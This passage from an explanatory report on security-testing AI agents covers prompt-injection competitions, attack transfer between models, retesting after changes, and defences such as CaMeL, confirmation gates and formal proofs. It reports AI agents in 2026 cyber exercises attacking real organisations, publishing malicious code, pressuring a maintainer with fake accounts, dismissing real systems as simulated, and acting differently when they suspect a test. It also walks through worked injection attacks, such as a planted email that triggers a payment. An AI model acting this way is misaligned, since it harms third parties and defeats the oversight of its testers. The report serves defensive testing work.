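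- The rates leave out harmful actions that the agent revealed to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions on its reply in about half of those. The office assistant's employee can't recall a contract from an outsider's inbox, even if the assistant admits to having sent it.
- Participants asked for a verdict on only a quarter of their attempts. The others count as failures.
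- The rates average over beginners and experts. A company with a skilled attacker faces that attacker's success rate, which is probably higher.

The number of scenarios in which anyone succeeded is a better measure of what a determined group can do. Attackers succeeded in all 37 scenarios in the final results against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 13 against Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker with one particular goal would therefore often have failed against Opus 4.5, even with the whole crowd's help.

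Successful attacks kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, takes this to mean that more effort always led to more successful attacks. This is true of the total, but the total may have grown faster than the number of distinct weaknesses, because the organisers removed only exact duplicates and participants could reuse a successful attack with small changes. One person contributed 63 nearly identical attacks, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

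#### Which attacks carry over to other models

After the competition, the researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had broken a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers suggest that an attack has to exploit a more fundamental weakness to break a robust model, one that other models share. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, but attacks that had broken the other robust models also tended to work on weaker ones.

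Because of this asymmetry, testers can be misled if they save money by developing attacks on a cheaper open model and replaying them against the agent to be released. If the agent runs on a more robust model, most of those attacks will fail, which is only weak evidence that the agent is secure. Attacks that have broken a model at least as robust as the agent's make a much better test. Attackers also benefit from working on the most robust model, because attacks that succeed there will often work on other companies' agents too.

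### What better models change

Some models are still much harder to attack than others. In the competition, attacks succeeded about once in 12 attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro and about once in 200 against Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who has to send every attempt to the victim would need far more attempts against the harder model, which gives the deployer many more chances to notice. The protection is weaker against someone who can rehearse on their own copy, because the deployer can't see the failed attempts.

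Choosing the most capable model doesn't reliably get you a robust one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%, respectively. Across all the models, the correlation between capability and resistance was weak and could easily have been due to chance. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that comparisons like this can help users decide which model to adopt for an agent.

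The comparison should match the intended use as closely as possible. Most models in the competition were easiest to attack when they used business tools, but Opus 4.5 was easiest to attack when it operated a graphical interface, where 1.1% of attempts succeeded, compared with 0.6% with tools. A developer choosing a model for the office assistant, which mostly calls mail and file tools, would care more about the 0.6% figure.

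### Figures for current models

Many of the older fixed tests no longer distinguish between the leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the latest models do nearly as well as possible on the commonly used tests, and gives this as one reason the company built the automated attacker that the paper introduces. Developers and outside testers now more often report how many attempts the attacker had. The following figures, from Gray Swan's tests of indirect prompt injection, give the chance that at least one of up to 15 attempts succeeds.

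| Model | Published | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 | 94.3% |

The July figures come from Anthropic's report on Opus 5, as quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The December figures come from Gray Swan's new public tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the two Gemini models did best and Anthropic's models were close behind. The figure for Kimi comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The July and December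 tests may have used different attacks, so small differences between the two dates mean little. The gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is far too large to explain that way, and both figures come from the same tracker.

A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. The formula for repeated attempts would give 3.0% after 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 2.0%, which again suggests that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Fifteen attempts is also a small number compared with the about 12,000 that participants in the public competition made against Opus 4.5.

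Some models have been tested with more attempts. Anthropic published a report with Claude Fable 5 in June, and a vendor's article on that report (Digital Applied, 2026) gives results for adaptive attacks on coding agents with 200 attempts per scenario. The attack success rate was 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8.

How well an agent resists an attack can depend on where the attack comes from. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks in OpenAI's tests and 97.13% of indirect ones. It failed about one direct attack in 10,000, but about one indirect attack in 35. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol's predecessor also had a low failure rate when attackers typed into the chat and a higher one when attacks arrived through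 tools and outside content. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' email. These percentages aren't comparable with Gray Swan's, because the attacks were different.

The Decoder reports that Opus 5, working as a browser agent with Anthropic's own protections, withstood every attack in 129 scenarios, an improvement on earlier models. A few weeks later, Rehberger attacked the Claude Code agent running Opus 5 and succeeded 60 to 80% of the time. The browser result could still be accurate for browsers, since he attacked a coding agent, but a deployer who applied it to the model in general would have been wrong by August.

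A newer model isn't always harder to attack, either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report on those two models, which were released in November 2026. During testing, OpenAI found that they resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and it adjusted how they refuse high-risk requests.

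## When do test results stop applying to the agent in use?

The office assistant's 600 trials covered one model version, one set of prompts, mail and file tools, standard permissions and an empty memory. Few agents keep the same setup for long. The model's provider releases a new version, a deployer connects another tool, or the agent saves information to its memory. After each change, the results may no longer apply to the agent in use, and someone has to decide how much of the testing to repeat.

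| Change | What can go wrong | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model resists some attacks less well or follows its rules differently | Everything, including a fresh adaptive search |
| Edited prompt | The edit loosens a rule or changes how the model treats untrusted text | Saved attacks, plus new ones aimed at the edited rule |
| Added tool or skill | Attackers gain a new harmful action and a new place to plant text | Attacks through the tool, attacks that use it, and combinations with older tools |
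| Wider permissions | The same attack does more damage | Goals that used to be out of reach, and the permission checks |
| Accumulated memory | Text planted in one session takes effect in another | Attacks spread over several sessions |
| New data source | More strangers can write to the agent, or it reveals restricted documents | Planted text and access rights in that source |
| Other agents | Another agent passes on an attack or completes part of it | The connected agents as one system |

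A new model version needs the most retesting because it affects every decision the agent makes. An update can also improve the average score while making individual cases worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found this in updates within several model families, and found no single warning sign, such as the new model's confidence, that predicted which answers would get worse. The paper used questions in subjects such as maths and coding, not attacks, but its results are a reason not to assume from a better average score that every earlier fix still works.

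Some changes are not announced. In a small manual trial, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider's infrastructure may have changed silently, but random variation could also explain the result. A deployer who can't tell which occurred should repeat some tests on a schedule as well as after announced changes.

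### How to retest after a change

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen regression suite, a fixed set of important tasks and past failures. The suite runs automatically whenever the model, prompt templates or document retrieval method changes, and after major updates to the documents. It uses the same judges as the original tests so that changes in the results can't come from a different scoring rule.

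*RADE* (2026) adds a second set of fresh cases and a measure of drift, the share of requests on which the old and new versions choose different outcomes. Suppose the office assistant's developer keeps 500 emails, and a new model version changes the outcome for 20 of them, for instance from refusing to sending. The drift is 4%. Some of those changes may be improvements, so the developer has to read all 20. Running the old version twice also helps, because random variation alone will produce some drift.

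The drift measure can't detect a change in content when the type of outcome stays the same. If both versions email a summary to a supplier, but only the new one includes a confidential price, the measure doesn't count that difference as drift. A frozen suite, like any fixed list of attacks, can also miss attacks that aren't on it, so a new model needs an adaptive search too.

Memory and data sources need their own tests. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends checking updates to a searchable document collection for poisoning and permission errors. For the office assistant, a tester could plant instructions in a newly connected folder and, in a separate test, ask for a document that the employee isn't allowed to read. The survey also recommends testing attacks that span several sessions. The 600 trials included no such attacks because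 each trial began with an empty memory.

### Why parts that pass alone can fail together

Testing only the new part can miss dangers that come from combining it with the rest of the agent, though it takes less work. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) gives an example with two skills and a policy against sending files out. One skill can read files but has no network access, and the other can send data over the network but can't read files. Each passes the check on its own, but an agent with both can break the policy by reading a file with one skill and sending it out with the other.

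*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that parts that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. Testing the parts separately would be enough if every harmful outcome required only one ability, because the combination could do nothing harmful that no part could do alone. That guarantee fails when a harmful outcome requires two abilities together and each part has only one of them, and better design of the individual parts can't restore it.

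The number of combinations also grows quickly as skills are added. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) counts the possible sequences in which a skill can use its abilities, with each ability used at most once. A mail skill that can read and send messages has four: read, send, read then send, and send then read. A payment skill that can look up and pay invoices also has four. An agent with both skills has 64, and testing each skill separately covers only eight of them.

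These proofs show that testing abilities separately cannot guarantee that they are safe together. They leave open whether most combinations are dangerous. An agent may never use two abilities together in a harmful way, so *When Safe Skills Collide* also runs agents to see whether the model calls the tools in pursuit of the forbidden goal.

The same problem arises between agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no list of approved agents can determine which pairs are safe. Suppose agents A1 and B1 each hold half of one harmful program, and A2 and B2 each hold half of another. A1 is harmless with B2, and A2 with B1, so each agent seems to belong on the list, but approving all four would also allow A1 and B1 to assemble a harmful program together. A monitor that reads everything the agents read could detect this, but if the office assistant exchanges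 messages with a supplier's agent, the assistant's deployer can usually monitor only its own side.

### The office assistant gets a payment tool

Suppose a deployer connects the assistant to a tool that pays an invoice once the employee approves it by email. The assistant has passed its 600 trials, and the tool's vendor has confirmed that the tool rejects approvals from any address but the employee's.

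An attacker then emails an invoice with a paragraph saying that the accounts system needs a short confirmation before anyone can summarise the message. The assistant sends the confirmation from the employee's address, the payment tool accepts it as approval, and the money goes to the attacker. The vendor tested whether strangers could send approvals, but not whether a stranger could get the employee's own assistant to send one. The assistant's judge would not have recorded a violation either, because no marked document left the company.

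The deployer therefore needs a new security requirement that no payment goes out unless the employee asked for it. The deployer also needs a judge that reads the payment log. The testers should attack through every place where a stranger can write, including the invoices and any text the payment tool returns. They should also repeat the old attacks on company files, because the new tool may provide another way to leak their contents. For example, an attacker might get the assistant to copy a confidential price into the reference line of a payment. Finally, they should check that the assistant can still pay a legitimate invoice.

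The original 600 trials still apply to customers who haven't connected the payment tool. For customers who have, the trials are at best weak evidence about file leaks, because even the description of a new tool changes the text the model receives.

### Testing against real systems

A test can also mislead when the agent is configured correctly but the test environment differs from the real one. A simulated mailbox might show only plain text, whereas the real mail program also displays attachments, calendar invitations and images from outside servers. An attack that depends on any of these can't succeed in the simulation. Connecting the agent to real services would solve this, but then its harmful actions could affect real people.

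*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in 2026 in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In these exercises, an agent has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models could attack. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

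Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release audits had suggested misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tested its models on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. At first, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that the internet was simulated. It then replayed parts of the runs after editing the evidence about whether the systems were real. Clearer signs that they were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing its task.

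The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident in July while testing agents that it had deliberately connected to the internet. According to its *Incident Report*, the testers wanted to give agents the same resources as a capable human attacker. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. In some runs, a faulty task description suggested that the agent could succeed only by going beyond the exercise, but agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

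The incidents aren't examples of prompt injection, since nobody hijacked these agents, but they still matter to anyone who validates an agent. A tester who attacks the office assistant is trying to make it do something harmful, so the test environment has to keep that action from causing real harm.

#### Instructions are not containment

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The technical report behind that post, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), shows that an instruction can have little effect. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack on the software project with simulated tools. They edited the summary of earlier work that the agent relied on, adding up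 to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 statements. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25. Yet when they asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Five of the other models tested also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. A tester who only interviews an agent can therefore misjudge what it will do.

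Other models responded differently to a change in the text. In Anthropic's replays, Claude Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when the text contained signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The same prompt rule may therefore work well with one model and poorly with another, which is another reason to retest the prompt when the model changes.

The incidents suggest several changes to how testers work:

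- Check from inside the environment that the agent can't reach outside systems. A statement in the prompt doesn't close a connection.
- Specify which systems the agent may attack, confirm that the task has a permitted solution, and give the agent a way to stop. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.
- Monitor the agent's actions during the run and be ready to stop it. Anthropic found that a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that everything was simulated.
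- Record the configuration of every run. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary, advises buyers to ask whether a tester who later discovers a faulty environment could identify the affected runs.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October AISI had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed its test designs, and could resume most of its testing.

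The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) addressed the same problem in *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026. The guidance is for organisations that test the cyber capabilities of models and agents or plan to use them in cyber defence. It concentrates on tests in which the agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or in which testers have reduced the model's safeguards. ASD advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its access, give it few permissions and short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. ASD warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. The guidance doesn't cover agents in ordinary use, but much of it would suit a test of the payment tool, where the credentials should work only on an account with no real money in it.

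### When the agent recognises the test

Containment makes a test safer but can make it less informative, because a model may notice that its surroundings are artificial and act differently. It may attack more freely than it would in reality if it thinks its targets are simulated, or behave better than it otherwise would if it suspects that its conduct is being tested.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or fewer. But the later models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, and in 89% its reasoning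 correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its attacks harder to interpret.

A model's statement that it is in a simulation doesn't excuse its behaviour. Models in the 2026 incidents described real systems as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that found such reasoning in 0.76% of internal use. They recommend treating harmful behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

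Other measurements are mixed. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, found signs that models suspected a test in 19% of hazardous tasks with a single exchange and 6% of those in which the model kept controlling the robot. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since obviously dangerous tasks might make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, a model noted that refusing might be the correct response to a test but still carried out the dangerous instruction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, in which effects differed in size and direction between models. Some of that research suggests that knowledge of tests can make a model behave more safely even if it never mentions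 a test, so testers can't rule out the problem by reading the model's reasoning.

More trials don't help much if the agent recognises them all as tests. Kaur argues that when a model switches to a single strategy for tests, testers learn little more than what that strategy is, however many trials they run. If the office assistant treated every nearly empty mailbox as a test, 600 clean trials would mainly show how it behaves with nearly empty mailboxes. A copy of a real mailbox with the private details replaced would be harder to recognise as a test. Testers can also ask the agent after each run what it thought the task was for, and compare its behaviour in the runs where it suspected a test with its behaviour in the rest.

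### What release can still reveal

In real use, an agent works with the deployer's own data and tools and faces actual attackers, all of which a simulation lacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the UK's cyber security agency advises real-time monitoring, the ability to halt an agent immediately, and regular reviews of how much autonomy it should have. Monitoring can also detect unannounced changes, such as a sudden rise in the number of payments the assistant proposes.

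But detection can be slow. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, reports that an Anthropic model sent police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days. It advises companies to use logs from the systems that receive an agent's requests, and to keep those logs where the agent can't alter them. For the office assistant, that means checking the bank's record of payments rather than the assistant's own account.

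A staged release limits how many people a missed flaw can harm. ASD (2026) advises increasing an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance improve. The deployer of the payment tool could begin with 20 employees and a low spending limit. But a trial period without incidents is weak evidence of security. If one hostile email in 1,000 triggers a payment and the group receives 200 hostile emails, there is an 82% chance that none of them will trigger one. Skilled attackers may also wait until the spending limit is higher.

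None of these measures can undo an irreversible harm, such as a contract sent to a competitor. Partly for this reason, the international guidance on agents, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI*, puts reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. A deployer can sometimes make an action reversible by delaying it. For example, holding every payment to a new account for a day would give someone time to cancel it. Holding every email to an outsider for a day would protect contracts the same way, but few employees would use an assistant that delayed their emails that long.

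## Can a whole class of flaw be ruled out?

If the office assistant has no way to send anything, it can't email a contract to a stranger, whatever the model decides. Nobody needs 600 trials to establish this. Few employees would want such an assistant, so researchers have looked for designs that keep the useful tools and still guarantee a stated property whatever the model outputs. Such a design can rule out a whole way of attacking the agent, which no number of clean trials can do. But the guarantee covers only the stated property, and it holds only if the software that enforces it works.

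### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is a leading design of this kind. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's suggestion to split the agent's work between two models. One can act but never reads untrusted text, and the other reads that text but can't act.

Suppose the employee asks the office assistant to find a supplier's new accountant in the morning's mail and send that person the latest contract. Going by the description of CaMeL that Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give in *CaMeLoT*, the request would go like this:

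1. The planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools, but none of the mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the messages, extract the accountant's address, fetch the contract, and send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the messages and stores them in a variable that the planning model never sees.
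3. The interpreter passes the messages to a quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns only what the program asked for, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and keeps track of which values it used to compute others.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". If the policy is that contracts may go only to people entitled to read them, an unknown address taken from an email fails the check.

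If one of the messages is the fake compliance notice, it can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program before anything opened the mail. If the employee had asked only for a summary, the program would contain no sending step. But the notice can still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as the accountant's. Splitting the models doesn't prevent that, so CaMeL needs the policy in step 5.

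Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use the term "control-flow integrity" for the protection against added steps. It means that a plan based only on trusted information determines which tools the agent can call and in what order. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the plan the agent follows. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, exploited this in an agent that operates a web browser. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice that needs closing. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site using only steps the plan allowed.

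### What CaMeL costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives CaMeL's published results on AgentDojo. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack within its threat model succeeded.

The threat model matters here because AgentDojo counted two attacks as successful. Garby, Gordon and Sands explain both in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). In one, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a document said, and the attacker had changed the document. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's check wrongly counted the quoted text as a successful attack.

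Other researchers have since rerun CaMeL and found that it can cost much more. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run of an adapted version on all of AgentDojo, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own design completed 59 and let four attacks through. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies off and on:

| | Policies off | Policies on |
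|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Ordinary tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| Successful attacks, both models | 5 of 622 | 0 of 588 |

The attack totals leave out runs that didn't finish. On this test, the policies nearly halved the agent's usefulness and stopped less than 1% of the attacks. Most of the protection came from planning before reading. For 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call that would never appear in the plan. But AgentDojo's attacks are older than CaMeL. An attacker who knew the design would presumably try to corrupt values instead of adding steps, and only the policies protect against that.

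A planning model can undo the protection through the program it writes. In one of the tasks that failed with the policies off, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named, so the attacker's file controlled the agent.

The drop in completed tasks also depends on the model. When Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on a set of multi-step professional tasks, the share completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, presumably because stronger models are better at writing code for data they haven't seen. Some tasks, such as "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar", will stay difficult however good the model is, because the untrusted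 text has to determine the action. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem in the area is working out which of these tasks can be secured.

### Sandboxes, permission rules and confirmations

Developers can add simpler controls to an existing agent, such as a sandbox that limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent's software can reach. If the office assistant's sandbox allows connections only to the company's mail server and drive, planted text can't make the assistant upload a contract to a website, but might still make it email one.

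Permission rules check each tool call. A system called Progent compares the tool's name and arguments with a list of rules, and its developers reported that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues then attacked the language model that writes and updates the rules, which looked like Progent's weakest part. Their attack presented the harmful action as already authorised by the user. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for a standard attack and 25.8% without Progent. Under the standard attack, the agent completed fewer tasks, 27% instead of 45%.

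This result comes from one handwritten attack on one small model, and the researchers' company builds products on this kind of defence. The researchers acknowledge that the attack may have been weak. They also warn that developers have tested most such systems mainly against fixed attacks. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had scored well in tests of that kind.

With recorded confirmation, the agent can take a risky action only after the user approves it. The protection depends heavily on exactly what the user approves, as Dongol (2026) shows in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*. In his example, an agent reads an email, Alice approves a reply, and the agent sends it. If her approval permits the next use of the mail tool, planted text can make the agent send out private data first. That uses up the approval, so the system blocks Alice's own reply. If she approves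 the exact message instead, planted text can trigger only that message.

People also tire of approving things and stop reading what they approve. Tracking where data came from can help, because the agent then only has to ask about risky combinations. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that agents with this tracking needed less human intervention while completing the same share of tasks.

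### Two defences with the same score

A test score doesn't show whether an attack failed because the model refused or because something else blocked it. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compared defences of both kinds on a simple agent, using 20 legitimate tasks and 30 malicious scenarios with 12 attacks each. An attack counted as successful only if it had a real effect, such as deleting a file or adding a transfer to a ledger.

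The hardened prompt told the model to ignore instructions in outside content and to take high-risk actions only at the user's explicit request. The confirmation gate blocked high-risk tools unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and the model could not write that record. The parameter sandbox checked each call's arguments against approved recipients and formats.

| Defence | Model proposed the harmful action | Attack succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
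|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 33.3% | 20 of 20 |
| Hardened prompt | 21.9% | 0% | 0 of 20 |
| Keyword filter | 49.2% | 20.0% | 20 of 20 |
| Confirmation gate | 49.7% | 0% | 20 of 20 |
| Parameter sandbox | 49.4% | 6.7% | 20 of 20 |

The hardened prompt and the gate each reduced the number of harmful actions carried out to zero. With the gate in place, the model proposed the harmful action about half the time, with all the details needed to carry it out, and the gate blocked it every time. With the hardened prompt, the model still proposed the action in about a fifth of cases but left out necessary details, so the call couldn't run. The prompt's result therefore depends on how this particular model responds to it. The agent also completed none of the legitimate tasks with the hardened prompt.

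Yin expects a strong enough attack to get past the prompt but couldn't produce one. Over seven rounds of adaptive attacks, the failure rates of the prompt and the gate both stayed at zero, while the keyword filter's climbed to 83%. This test bed alone therefore wouldn't justify preferring the gate to the prompt, and the case for the gate rests on how it works.

The scores did differ on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without a defence, 4.3% of attacks succeeded. The hardened prompt and keyword filter together let through 1.9%, and the gate and parameter sandbox together let through 0.5% (three of 576), though the difference between the two pairs could be due to chance. All three attacks that got past the gate and sandbox changed the user's password. The gate's rule compared the recipient of each action with an approved list, and a password change has no recipient, so the rule let it through.

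The study is small, and its single author also built the test bed and the four defences. The gate and sandbox did not clearly improve results in AgentDojo's other three workplaces. But other studies also report zero successful attacks where the cause is unclear. In a version of AgentDojo where several agents work together, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks both with and without CaMeL. They warn that the result without CaMeL may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity to better ones.

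### What a proof covers

Nobody can prove that a language model will refuse every malicious email, but a gate or an interpreter follows fixed rules, so researchers can prove things about it. Dongol's proofs, which he checked with proof software, compare two agents that follow the same plan, each with a monitor that allows or denies every tool call. The first agent's model may obey planted text, while the second's never does. Dongol calls the first agent secure if an attacker can never use planted text to get private data from it that they couldn't also have got from the second.

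Dongol's definition compares what an injection reveals with what the attacker could have got without it, because useful agents reveal some private data on purpose. If Alice wants her assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, a rule against revealing any private data would stop the assistant from doing this. Under the definition, an injection that gets the calendar sent is acceptable, because the attacker could have got it by requesting a meeting. An injection that also gets a password reset code sent counts as a leak.

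His main theorem concerns a "fence". When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that planted text could call. The agent is then secure whatever its plan and whatever the attacker writes. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call, that private data doesn't influence when the model obeys, and that the attacker can't see the timing of messages. Withdrawing the tools later isn't enough, because the model could use them in the meantime.

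A restriction that ruled out the whole class of flaw would stop the office assistant from replying to an email after reading it. A monitor that blocks everything would also meet the definition of security, so someone still has to test whether the agent can do its job.

The proofs also don't cover attacks that do damage without revealing anything, such as deleting the employee's files. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) applies a similar comparison to unwanted actions. One example is an agent that pays the attacker and then the bill, although its plan contains only one payment. Dongol's proofs exclude agents whose model chooses every tool call as it goes, such as the office assistant, so its developer would have to rebuild it around a fixed plan before the theorem applied.

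Even then, the theorem holds only if the real system meets seven conditions:

- The plan runs as written, and the model can't skip or alter steps.
- Every tool call goes through the monitor.
- Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the agent to read it.
- A refused call has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker can't observe the agent's internal steps. For example, showing the user a reply must not load an image from the attacker's server.
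- A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content.
- Attackers can't write to the sources that the system trusts. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders doesn't qualify.

The flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app, with its planted memories and invisible image, would have broken at least two of these.

CaMeL also depends on the user's request being trustworthy. If the employee pastes a stranger's text into the request, the planning model treats it as the employee's own words. The same thing can happen even if the user is careful, when one agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first two agents correctly handled the instruction as untrusted data, but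 the summary containing it became part of the request to the third agent. That agent's planning model added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers propose sending data between agents separately from instructions, so that the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data.

### An attack that follows the rules

Suppose the developer rebuilds the office assistant on CaMeL, with a policy that contracts may go only to approved suppliers. The employee asks it to send each supplier the document that supplier requested this morning. One supplier has asked for "contract 2207", which is the company's contract with a competitor.

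The plan is to extract the document number from each email, fetch the document and send it to the supplier who asked. This supplier is on the approved list and the employee asked the assistant to send the document, so the policy allows the call and the supplier learns its competitor's prices.

The interpreter worked correctly, and the email contained nothing a detector would flag as an injection. A stricter policy could allow each contract to go only to the company named in it. But someone has to think of that rule beforehand, and it would also stop the employee from sending a contract to the company's lawyers.

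Garby and colleagues met a similar problem with their agent, whose data tracking they had proved correct. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A data-tracking rule could have prevented this only by barring the agent from acting on any untrusted file, which would also have made the legitimate task impossible.

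An attack can also do harm without a forbidden tool call. If a forged email says a supplier has changed banks, an accurate summary will pass the false account number to the employee, who may then send money to that account. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly said they did not aim to prevent misleading text.

### What is left to test

Testers still need to look for policies that are wrong. *Agenra* (2026) describes a formally verified monitor and points out that the monitor can't enforce a rule nobody wrote. The monitor also relies on the application to describe the tools and label the data sources correctly. If someone tampers with the company's address book, the monitor can follow its rules exactly and still approve the wrong recipient. To find missing rules, testers can ask people who haven't read the policy to list what the agent must never do, then test whether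 the agent can do it.

A policy can also be wrong because it blocks too much. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to pay a new landlord, whose account number the attacker uses in other tests. Leaving that number off a list of approved accounts blocks the rent payment, but including it lets those attacks through. Tests that contain only attacks would miss the blocked payment.

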